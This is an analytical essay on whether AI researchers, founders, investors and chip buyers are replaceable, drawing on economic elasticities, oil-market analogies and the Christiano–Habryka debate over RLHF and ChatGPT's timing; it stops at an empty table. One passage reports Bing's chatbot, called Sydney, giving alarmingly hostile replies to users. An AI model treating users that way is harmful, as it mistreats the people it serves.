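If labs could easily replace their best researchers, they would have little reason to pay them extraordinary sums. In 2025, reports spread that Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) reports that Altman said publicly that Meta was making offers, and that the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann called such sums cheap compared with the value the company creates. A Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*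 (钟, 2026) cites press reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years and puts average stock pay at OpenAI at about $1.5 million, but cautions that some of the circulating figures are inflated.

Pay like this shows that a lab sees a big difference between its first choice and its second, but not that the first choice speeds up AI by a corresponding amount. 宁 argues that buyers bid according to what they would lose if a rival got the person. A lab might pay $50 million to keep a researcher away from a competitor because the hire affects which lab wins, even if the field would advance at much the same speed either way.

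Pay further down the scale is more useful for estimating elasticities. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the hiring boom, quotes an employee of a large technology company as saying that an ordinary AI researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year, up from 1 million the year before. When pay doubles in a year, the supply of qualified people is probably not keeping up with demand, which suggests that e_s is low and that a newcomer adds most of a job. A headhunter in the same report says only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining run, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

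High pay does eventually bring in new people. 钟 cites a count by *The Atlantic* of more than 80 professors whom Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from American universities over the past few years. Recruits' motives matter too. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reported that Amodei had warned staff that more and more people were joining for the money rather than the mission. Such people will also leave for better pay, which raises e_s and makes each of them easier to replace. A lab whose staff joined for the mission looks more like the charities in O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's analysis, where one more such person adds more than half a job.

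Much of the hiring that makes the news moves AI researchers between employers without changing how many there are. 宁 cites a data provider's figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reported that nearly 70 specialists had left ByteDance's main model team over the past year, about 30 of them for Tencent.

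Researchers who switch labs can still change how fast the field moves. 智能涌现 describes how they carry "recipes" with them, such as how to mix training data and which experiments have already failed, so a lab that hires the right person can quickly catch up with its rivals. But a move also breaks up a team, and the studies of inventors suggest that this makes people less productive. Labs can avoid part of that loss by hiring colleagues together. *Teams and Bankruptcy*, by Baghai, Silva and Ye, found that inventors who depended on teamwork produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt, but those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic in June 2026, two colleagues who had worked on the protein-prediction system AlphaFold followed, according to 新智元.

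Researchers who are hard to replace also have influence over their employers. Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (October 2026) that elite researchers were leading a revolt inside the AI companies and reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. An engineer whom the lab could replace next month has much less influence. So the people who can least credibly say that someone else would have done their job are also the ones who could do most to change what a lab does, whether by staying and objecting or by threatening to leave.

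### When AI writes most of the code

AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, and under the labour formula this could increase the number of jobs a new engineer adds. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan expected demand for labour to be fairly inelastic in knowledge industries, because employers there had no easy substitute for skilled people. AI agents are such a substitute, and if a lab can switch between engineers and agents as their prices change, e_d rises. With e_s at 1, an increase in e_d from 0.5 to 3 raises the number of jobs a newcomer adds from 0.33 to 0.75. It is then less likely that another person would have filled the newcomer's job, even though machines can do more of the work. But the number of jobs added becomes a poor guide to output, which is what matters for harm.

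How much an extra engineer adds then depends on what the lab is short of, which may not be money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read Anthropic's stock market filing as showing $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in commitments for computing power. If good judgement is scarce, an engineer who directs many agents well could add more than a programmer ever did, but if the shortage is of chips, each new engineer adds less because they compete with colleagues for the same machines.

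Suppose a lab has 1,000 engineers and that 1% more of them would make its research 0.3% faster. One more engineer then speeds it up by 0.03%, or about 2.6 hours of progress over a year. If the replacement rate is a half, the engineer's counterfactual impact is about 1.3 hours. Replacement only halves the figure, which is small mainly because the engineer is one of a thousand and because research also depends on chips. An engineer who argues that someone else would have done the work is often really making a different excuse, that their own contribution is small.

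A researcher whose idea makes the whole lab 1% faster for a year brings its work forward by more than three and a half days, about 33 times as much as that engineer. This doesn't account for the chance that someone else would have filled the job or had the idea. This may matter most for people who work on automating AI research. Mowshowitz describes that as Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If it works, later engineers will add less and less, and much of people's effect on the speed of AI will come from those who helped to automate the research.

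## Whether the money and computing power would have gone to another lab

A new AI lab that raises a billion dollars may be taking money that other labs would have raised, or bringing in money that would otherwise have stayed out of AI. Taking money, staff or chips that rivals would otherwise have used is called displacement. If investors have set aside a fixed sum for AI, the founders can fairly say that the same money would have built AI without them. But if investors will back any team they believe in, the founders have increased the total invested in AI, and some of that money might otherwise have gone into property or government bonds.

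People who say that someone else would have built it often mention how much money investors are waiting to put into AI. This is a good excuse for an investor, because others would have stepped in, but it tends to count against a founder, because it means the new lab could have raised its money without taking any from other labs.

### Why an investor and a founder cannot both be replaceable

The formula for jobs also works for capital, with investors in place of workers and labs in place of employers. The price is the return investors demand, which depends on how large a share of the company they get for their money. Here e_s measures how much more money investors offer when the return on AI rises, and e_d measures how much more money labs raise when investors demand a lower return.

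If one investor refuses to fund AI, labs have to offer slightly better terms. This attracts other investors, who replace e_s/(e_s + e_d) of the missing money. Now suppose that all the investors are willing but nobody founds a particular lab. The money it would have raised needs another use, so investors accept slightly worse terms. Other labs then raise e_d/(e_s + e_d) of it, and the rest leaves AI. With e_d at 1, the results are:

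| Elasticity of the supply of capital (e_s) | Share of a missing investor's money that others supply | Share of a missing lab's money that other labs raise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed pool) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0 |

The two shares always add up to 1, so the more confident an investor can be that someone else would have provided the money, the less a founder can claim that someone else would have used it. A founder could still be replaceable if a second team would have started a similar lab and raised the same investment. But when money is plentiful, the scarce resource is teams that investors trust, and the founder belongs to one of them.

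The answer also depends on the length of time considered. A venture firm that has already raised $1 billion for AI will spend it on AI, so the pool of money may be nearly fixed over a year or two. Later the firm asks its investors for more money, and a run of promising new labs makes it easier to raise a bigger fund.

### How fast breakaway labs raise money

Researchers who leave established labs have recently raised very large sums within months. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, and it had raised $1 billion by September. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, and it had raised about $2 billion by July. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, and three colleagues started Discovery Loop to build AI for science and engineering. By 2 December it had raised $1.2 billion from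 venture firms, Google's parent company Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, according to *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026). One of those individuals was Geoffrey Hinton, who in 2023 had consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would have done his work.

Dean calls the round oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more than the company took, so a typical investor could have dropped out without leaving it short. This also suggests that a lack of money was not what had kept such a lab from existing earlier. Dina (2026) reports in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* that Lightspeed, one of the venture firms in the round, had been in talks in September to help lead an investment of up to $700 million in Emulate, a startup of former Google DeepMind researchers. Lightspeed's interest in one new lab evidently did not stop it from backing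 another. This is only weak evidence that the pool of money can grow, because a large firm can spread a fixed fund over several companies.

Even if the pool of investment money is fixed, it may be a pool for technology or medicine in general, in which case a new AI company can still draw money into AI. Dina (2026), in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup*, reported that Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was in talks to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug-discovery company that had no name or product. If Wang had stayed at OpenAI, that money might well have gone to another drug company, and none of it to a frontier lab.

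These examples probably make money look easier to raise than it is, since teams that fail to raise any seldom make the news. A lab that brings in new money can also still take its staff from other labs. Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's startup, valued at $5 billion, added six "cofounders" in September, including veterans of Google DeepMind (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). A founder therefore has to estimate displacement separately for money and for people.

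The sums are still small by the industry's standards. Companies founded by former DeepMind researchers have raised $14 billion or more since 2021, according to AI Directory, a website that credits the data firms PitchBook and Dealroom. Anthropic alone had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public. A successful lab brings most of its money into AI long after it is founded, and some of that money comes from customers. Customers' money is more likely than investors' money to have gone to another lab otherwise, because a company that pays Anthropic for a coding assistant would probably have paid OpenAI or Google for one.

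### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on where to give, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. Some critics think OpenAI has left the world less time to prepare for advanced AI and hold the grant partly responsible. Whether they are right about the grant depends on what OpenAI would have done without it.

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected much less of the benefit to come from the money than from a partnership, which it expected to provide most of it. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy also noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of funding. If Open Philanthropy had declined, OpenAI could have asked its other backers for more or started its next fundraising earlier, so the replacement rate for the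 money was probably high. It was probably a little below 1, because a lab that has to raise money sooner has fewer results to show and may give up on an experiment that would have worked.

A lab that can easily get money elsewhere has little reason to trade a board seat for it. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, a critical essay from 2017, concluded that OpenAI traded the seat mainly for Open Philanthropy's public backing as a safety project. By the essay's count, the $30 million grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hardly anyone else could have given that endorsement, so it was much harder to replace than the money. If it helped OpenAI recruit people who were worried about AI and would otherwise have stayed away, the grant may have sped up AI even if the money did not.

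Karnofsky defended the grant years later in a podcast interview with Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and that this is bad. But he guessed that without OpenAI there would have been a similar company that cared less about the risks. He added that the grant was a separate matter, because much of its purpose was to gain a role in OpenAI's early decisions.

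He was right to separate the two. OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the grant, so the idea that a similar company would have taken its place might defend the founders but not the funder. The case for the grant depends mostly on what the board seat changed, and Karnofsky gave no example in his answer. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences" in what OpenAI did. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, her brother Dario and Paul Christiano. Anyone with those ties would have found it hard to judge impartially how much difference his own presence made.

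### Tallinn's plan to displace careless money

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, invested in AI companies because he feared what they were building. "I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. His plan depends on a lab raising the same amount with or without him. If so, his investment does not speed up the lab, and it replaces money from an investor who would not have asked about safety.

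But the displaced investor still has the money and may put it into a rival lab, just as a job candidate who loses out at one lab may join another. Tallinn's plan works best if that investor does not invest in AI at all. The plan fails if no one else would have invested in Tallinn's place, because his money then adds to the total invested in AI.

Jaan Tallinn was probably easy to replace as an investor in DeepMind. In a correction to the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. By contrast, he led a $124 million round at Anthropic soon after the company began. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms and reassures other investors, and few people rich enough to do that were also worried about AI. Tallinn had doubts at the time. He told Semafor that it was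 great to have a lab focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation", since one more competitor might speed up the rest.

By 2023 he thought the plan had failed. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Anthropic and the other labs he had funded did not sign it. In 2026 he told Hsu, who hosts the podcast *Manifold*, that each stakeholder had less and less of a voice as Anthropic grew. Asked whether he had played a role in Anthropic's decision to delay the release of Mythos, a very capable model, he said not directly.

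Tallinn's influence faded because Anthropic no longer needed his money. The $131 billion it had on hand in 2026 was about a thousand times as much as it had raised in the round he led. An investor can't pressure a company by threatening to withhold money that it can easily get elsewhere. Anyone who invests to displace careless money is in this position, because the plan assumes that careless investors would otherwise supply it. Tallinn could still have done good by helping the right lab at the start. In 2023 he considered Anthropic far more careful than any other lab he had seen, though he was not sure that anyone should be doing such work.

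### What happens when oil stays in the ground

Nobody has good estimates of these elasticities for AI funding, but economists have them for oil, where the same argument has a long history. American environmental reviews often assumed that other countries would produce any oil the United States did not. That would mean closing an oil field does nothing for the climate. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) disputes the assumption.

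Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* why other producers almost certainly don't replace all the oil lost when a field closes. With less oil for sale, the price rises, which leads other producers to pump more but also leads some buyers to drive less or switch to an electric car. The price stops rising once the extra production and the reduced consumption together make up for the missing oil. The share that other producers replace is therefore e_s/(e_s + e_d), the same formula as for a missing investor.

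Prest and colleagues collected nine estimates of the long-run elasticity of supply, which average 0.42, and 21 estimates for demand, which average 0.33 in absolute value. Dividing 0.42 by the sum of the two averages, 0.75, gives a replacement rate of 56%.

If the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day and somebody shuts down fields that produce one million, the price rises by about 1.33%. Other producers then pump about 560,000 more barrels a day, and consumers use about 440,000 fewer.

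As with jobs, the rate reaches 100% only if buyers ignore the price or supply is unlimited at the going price. It is zero only if the other producers can't pump any more or buyers abandon oil at the slightest price increase. None of these conditions is realistic. Prest and colleagues also consider a theory in which producers eventually extract all their oil whatever happens. A higher price would then change only when they pump it, so in the long run they would replace nothing. Prest and colleagues reject this theory too, because cheap alternatives will probably leave some oil in the ground for good.

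The exact replacement rate is much less certain than the fact that it lies between zero and 100%. Pairing the lowest supply estimate with the highest demand estimate gives a rate of about 32%, and the opposite pairing gives about 82%. Nobody can check the rate directly, because no one can tell which barrels pumped elsewhere were a response to the closure.

An earlier and much debated study, Erickson and Lazarus's (2014) *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, estimated the effect of adding supply through a planned pipeline from the Canadian oil sands to the United States. It found that each extra barrel produced because of the pipeline would raise world consumption by 0.6 barrels and displace 0.4 barrels from elsewhere, as Davis (2014) summarizes. Whether the pipeline would increase production at all mattered even more. Replying to a critic, Lazarus and Erickson (2014)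 acknowledged deep uncertainty and gave a range from zero to 110 million tonnes of added emissions a year, depending on how much the pipeline increased production.

Another critic, Amy Meyers Jaffe, objected that a later study of the same kind relied on a computer simulation with arbitrary assumptions about what Saudi Arabia would do. Erickson (2018), in *Comments of Peter Erickson, SEI*, replied that the model was a simple ratio of elasticities drawn from real experience, which already included Saudi Arabia's behaviour. That is a good answer as long as Saudi Arabia keeps behaving as it did before. Past averages would be a less reliable guide to what frontier labs would do, because there are only a few of them and each can change its plans in response to another.

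The quality of the substitute also matters for oil. Canadian oil sands cause about 650 kilograms of emissions per barrel, compared with a world average of 520. Prest and colleagues estimate that leaving a barrel of oil sands in the ground cuts emissions by about 350 kilograms if ordinary oil replaces part of the missing supply, and by 280 if other oil sands do. Emissions fell in nearly 99% of their 1.53 million simulations, which used different assumptions. An oil company could therefore use the replaceability argument to reduce its share of the blame by something like half, but not to zero.

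### Chips in the short run and the long run

Oil producers and investors are suppliers, but a lab is a buyer of chips. If it stops buying, rivals and other customers take a share of its chips equal to e_d/(e_s + e_d), where e_d is the elasticity of demand and e_s is the elasticity of supply. The same formula applies to the money of a missing lab. For advanced chips, e_s is low over a few months because new factories take years to build. If e_d is 1 and e_s is 0.1, others take 91% of the chips. If the chipmaker has a waiting list, the chips go to the next customer on it, and the replacement rate is close to 1. Of all the markets for AI's inputs, the chip market provides the best evidence for the replaceability argument.

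The fixed supply of chips also weakens the case against founders in the short run. A new lab may bring a billion dollars of new money into AI, but while the number of chips is fixed, much of that money goes into outbidding other labs, so total spending on AI rises faster than the total amount of computing. Money for salaries runs into a similar limit when there are few qualified researchers to hire.

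Over several years, though, orders lead suppliers to build more. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. In 2026 Tallinn put worldwide spending on AI infrastructure, including energy, at very roughly $1 trillion a year, while Hsu recalled that in an earlier conversation they had put spending on improving AI in the hundreds of billions at most. These figures are loose and may not cover quite the same things, but spending this large suggests that the supply of machines is growing. Anthropic's commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power also give suppliers a reason to build. If e_s rises to 2 over such a period, rivals take only a third of the computing power a missing lab would have bought, and the other two-thirds is never built.

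Some of the chips a lab gives up may also go to customers who do not train frontier models, such as a company that runs an existing model for its call centre. Giving up the chips would then slow AI progress more than the replacement rate for chips suggests. Tallinn believes about half of the world's computing power already serves AI, mostly to train the next generation of models. If he is right, a large share of the freed chips would still go to training.

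A founder should therefore use long-run elasticities, because a lab that lasts five years will affect how many factories and data centres get built in that time. A lab that considers stopping for a few months should use short-run elasticities, which imply that rivals would get nearly all the chips it gave up. But a lab that delays one training run can use the same chips for other research or to serve its customers, in which case its rivals gain no computing power from the delay.

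## Whether the ideas and products would have appeared anyway, and how soon

A lab with enough money, staff and chips still has to come up with the right idea and commit to it. Scientists often make the same discovery independently, as Scheele and Priestley did with oxygen, so a good idea will probably occur to someone else before long. Deciding to spend heavily on it, or to release an unreliable product, can take years longer because it depends on what a few executives believe.

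### What rivals learn from a release

A release shows executives that something works, so they no longer fear wasting money on a dead end. It may also show them that customers want it. They often learn how to build it too, from a published paper or by trying the product.

OpenAI's rivals learned these things about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, in stages. In June 2020 OpenAI let outside developers use GPT-3, a model far larger than its predecessors, and published papers on how it had built GPT-3 and how such models improve with size. Researchers elsewhere took notice, but most executives did not. The journalist Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that Jeff Dean urged his colleagues at Google to pool their computing power and train one giant model, and that Google's leaders did not adopt the plan until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Meta had to scrape together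 computing power on their own initiative. DeepMind put more resources into language models, but Geoffrey Irving, one of the people there who argued for working on them, had recently arrived from OpenAI.

Executives still lacked evidence of demand, which they got after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The large labs had therefore known about the idea for more than two years before most of them made it a priority.

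### Christiano's defence of RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the lab adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, as a first step towards AI that does what people want. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. If RLHF made chatbots good enough to sell, this safety work also sped up AI development.

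*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) defended that research eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano made what he called a wild guess about his own effect. He thought his work on RLHF and early language models probably put him among the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was there, and so brought powerful AI a few days closer (0.3% of four years is a little over four days). He did not think that bringing forward a "wakeup" like ChatGPT by a week did major harm, because so few people were working to reduce AI's risks in 2018 that losing a week of their work mattered little.

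Christiano's numbers are small because he expected substitutes. A lab can also make a model helpful by having it imitate good answers, and he thought this worked nearly as well as RLHF. As models improved, more people would have had a commercial reason to try RLHF itself. By the time it mattered, he argued, its arrival was overdetermined, meaning that any one of several groups would have been enough to bring it about. He pointed to John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman already specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. More generally, safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so Christiano expected them to contribute little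 of its total progress.

Christiano also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much time. He thought people would have gone on underestimating AI, then invested faster once they noticed their mistake. Researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang, and he guessed that it would cancel most of the benefit of the delay.

A commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing, and that if they would not have, it had done harm by making AI more powerful. Christiano answered, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He added that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering.

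He was right, but the same goes for the harm. If RLHF arrived a year early, safety researchers gained a year, and so did companies that wanted to sell chatbots. He conceded that the safety researchers had gained less than he had hoped. He had expected more ambitious methods that build on RLHF to start working on fairly small models, but the models had to be about a hundred times larger than he expected. Safety researchers could have worked on something else until other people developed RLHF. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work.

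### Habryka's objections

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, doubted that the substitutes existed. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, the only substantial difference he could see between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Apart from Anthropic, no other lab focused on making AI more powerful had set up RLHF, and he did not count Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He did not count Schulman either, because he thought Schulman cared about safety and would have dropped RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have dropped it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

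Habryka was right to ask for independent substitutes. Someone else's work shows that a person was replaceable only if that work would have happened without them, and work by close colleagues with the same worries and the same employer often doesn't meet this condition. An RLHF team at DeepMind might not have been an independent substitute either, because Irving had led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models before he moved there.

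He also recalled that before ChatGPT, some people working on RLHF had told him it might well not happen without them, which was a reason to think their work valuable. After RLHF helped start a boom, the claim that it was inevitable became a reason not to blame them. Christiano replied that he had always expected RLHF to come sooner or later, and that the point of doing it early was to get started on the next problem. That position is consistent, but it lets him claim only modest credit.

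The two also disagreed about why ChatGPT had succeeded. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had greatly improved the underlying model since GPT-3, and that anyone could use ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI had offered the earlier models mainly to developers. OpenAI had also accidentally provided a rough test of RLHF's effect. Its models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 shared the same base, but OpenAI had trained the first to imitate highly rated answers and the second with RLHF. One commenter, who used these models most days, said the big improvement had come with 002 and the step to 003 was much less clear. Another found ChatGPT obviously better at conversation than 002.

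Habryka thought RLHF helped more by stopping a model from giving bad answers, which had ruined earlier chatbots. In February 2023 he thought the chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine, Bing, proved this. Users who got it to call itself Sydney received some alarmingly hostile replies. Habryka relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF. He called Sydney "economically unviable" and treated it as an example of what the next best method could do. A commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney kept repeating itself, which neither text-davinci-002 nor LaMDA, a chatbot that Google had not fully released, had done without RLHF.

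Google's later disclosures give Habryka some support. According to PPC Land, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast in April 2026 that the internal version of LaMDA had been "a lot more toxic" and that this was one reason the company did not release it. So at least one rich company had a capable chatbot without RLHF and thought its bad answers made it unfit to sell. Google might have solved that problem another way, but it had not done so in 2022.

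### How many weeks ChatGPT was worth

Habryka had guessed that ChatGPT alone added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable because many other things had also influenced investment, including the existence of OpenAI and decisions at Google, and their combined effects could not far exceed the total.

Habryka then estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, supposed that it could vary by about half, and attributed half of that variation to how well products did. The variation due to products was therefore $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion is between 8% and 20% of that. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. On that definition, he was probably happy to accept $10 billion, or 2% to 5% of the total. He also corrected his own objection by noting that the variances of independent causes add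 up, and variance is the square of the typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion.

Christiano estimated that powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka expected much of the new money to go to companies aiming directly at human-level AI, where he guessed each dollar would speed up progress three to five times as much as elsewhere. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between Google and Microsoft. When he saw the estimate of 100 million users, he raised his own estimate of ChatGPT's impact by another 50%.

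These figures are for the release as a whole. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share of his original estimate at least four to eight weeks, even if nobody else would have developed the method later. Christiano estimated a few days for his work. Their dispute is therefore over a period between a few days and a few months, and neither thought that RLHF determined whether powerful AI would be built at all.

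Christiano also suggested a better way to count the money, by asking how much spending ChatGPT had brought forward and by how long. Suppose companies raised their spending by $40 billion a year because of ChatGPT, and would otherwise have done so three months later. ChatGPT would then have added $10 billion in total, however long the boom lasted. If companies would otherwise have waited two years, it would have added $80 billion.

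The boom has since grown far beyond anything in this exchange. Google alone planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. That total is close to the low end of Habryka's figure for the whole world three years earlier. More is also now known about how close ChatGPT's rivals were.

### The months around ChatGPT's launch

By the autumn of 2022 three companies had chatbots that they were holding back or had not finished. Google's was LaMDA, which had become famous when a Google engineer decided that it was sentient. Pichai told the podcast that with LaMDA Google had "even conceived the product", and in May 2022 the company had offered the public a limited version called AI Test Kitchen. He said that Google also had a higher bar for release because of its long experience of measuring search quality. At a staff meeting in December 2022,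 Pichai and Dean gave a more commercial reason. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that they wanted to move "conservatively" because of Google's size and the "reputational risk". CNBC reported that Dean contrasted Google with small startups, which have less to lose from a wrong answer.

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in early 2022. By its own account, the company chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it.

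At OpenAI, some employees were building a "super-assistant", and Schulman was working separately on a chat interface. OpenAI officials at one point considered launching the assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, the company's next large model, according to Inside Retail's copy of a Reuters story. Then, in mid-November, they heard rumours about Anthropic's chatbot. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) cites four people who said Altman immediately ordered staff to rush out a competing product. ChatGPT appeared two weeks later. Few people at OpenAI expected much from it. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, said in an interview quoted by Willison (2025), "None of us were that enamored by it."

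If this account is right, OpenAI rushed to release a chatbot because it had heard that Anthropic had built Claude. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back therefore did not keep chatbots from the public for long, and may even have made them public sooner.

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red" and moved teams onto new AI products, as 9to5Google's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT* reported, citing the New York Times. Google demonstrated a chatbot called Bard in February 2023, and the demonstration went so badly that staff questioned Pichai about the company's plans at a meeting in early March. Mollman (2023) called the event "demoralizing". By early April Google had moved Bard from LaMDA to a larger model, PaLM, but Fortune (2023) reported that a campaign group could still easily trick it into producing misinformation. Google later merged its two main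 AI research groups and started work on its Gemini models. Anthropic released Claude a few months after ChatGPT, and said in March 2023 that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

The plan for March 2023 is the best evidence about timing, and it suggests that OpenAI's hurry brought a popular chatbot forward by three to four months. Christiano had guessed something similar without knowing of the plan, writing in the comments on his post that the public would sooner or later have caught up with what language models could do, "probably at the GPT-4 release". But officials had only considered the plan, and a first chatbot based on the stronger GPT-4 might have startled the public and investors even more. Some of the lost time would then soon have been made up, a small example of the overhang Christiano described.

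However, this comparison still assumes that OpenAI builds the chatbot. The plan for March shows what one hurried decision changed, but not how long the world would have waited for a chatbot if OpenAI had never existed. Google is the obvious substitute for that comparison. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes Pichai as saying in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line".

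There are good reasons to think Google would have taken longer. Pichai also said that its chatbot still had many problems, and that when ChatGPT launched he knew "the window had shifted", presumably meaning that the public would now tolerate a flawed chatbot. Without ChatGPT, the risk to Google's reputation would have been just as great the following spring. Pichai also had an obvious motive to say Google was nearly ready, since it had missed an opportunity. Bard's quick release doesn't settle the question, because Google was responding to ChatGPT and released a product that fell short of the standard it had claimed to hold. Claude's release date doesn't settle it either, because Anthropic justified the timing by pointing to what others had already released.

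### Who made the bet on bigger models

In his exchange with Habryka, Christiano volunteered that people like him, who worried about safety, could be criticized more strongly for having helped to train the language models themselves than for their work on RLHF. In 2025 a critic within the AI safety movement made that criticism at length and called the future founders of Anthropic "moderate accelerationists".

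Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Hao reports that some of Amodei's colleagues wanted to grow the models gradually. He insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a lot. He reasoned that OpenAI should build the biggest model as fast as it could but delay releasing it, to leave time to make it safe. But OpenAI began to offer GPT-3 commercially in the summer of 2020, apparently against his wishes. Amodei and several other future Anthropic founders had also published a paper in January 2020 on how predictably language models improve with size, and anyone at a rival lab could read it.

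The critic mainly argues that no one else was about to make this bet. Google's leaders had rejected Dean's plan. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars for such an expensive technology without saying exactly what it was for. Even OpenAI's own funding may have depended on the bet. In 2019, Microsoft was considering investing its first billion dollars in OpenAI, but Bill Gates was not impressed by the lab's robotic hand or its game-playing AI. He changed his mind after researchers showed him an enlarged GPT-2 that April. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

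The critic tried to answer several defences of scaling that people at OpenAI had offered. The first was that someone else would have scaled up models soon enough. Karnofsky likewise guessed that a similar but less careful company would have taken OpenAI's place. Christiano made a related point in 2023, that ordinary language researchers at Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and that Alec Radford's work at OpenAI on training it to predict text had nothing to do with safety.

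The second defence was that a lab had to build large models before it could make them safe. The critic replied that researchers had made no safety breakthrough big enough to justify the speed-up, and that any company would have had to make its chatbot behave reasonably well to satisfy customers and regulators.

The third was the overhang. Christiano wrote that in hindsight this effect seemed real, and guessed that it outweighed all the extra safety work that slower progress would have made possible. The critic objected that large models also create demand for chips, so chipmakers build more. The objection holds to some extent in the long run, since chipmakers would probably have built fewer chips without OpenAI's orders, and latecomers would have had less spare hardware to catch up with.

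The critic's evidence is good for 2019 and 2020, when few other companies were willing to spend so much on a language model, but weaker for later years. Google had trained PaLM before ChatGPT appeared, so its leaders were not as inactive as the critic suggests, though they had already seen GPT-3 and might not have gone so far without it. The same amount of computing also gets cheaper each year, so an experiment that needed a billionaire's approval in 2019 would eventually have needed only a department's budget. A delay of a few years is possible, but nobody has shown how to tell whether it would have been that long or only one year.

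Amodei may not have been hard to replace, even if OpenAI was. Hao reports that Sutskever wanted to test his belief in scaling, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to take the biggest gamble possible. With those three in charge, OpenAI might well have built something like GPT-3 without Amodei, though perhaps more slowly.

The various estimates of how much time people at OpenAI took away differ enormously, partly because they concern different acts and different milestones:

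| Act | Source of the estimate | Time brought forward | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
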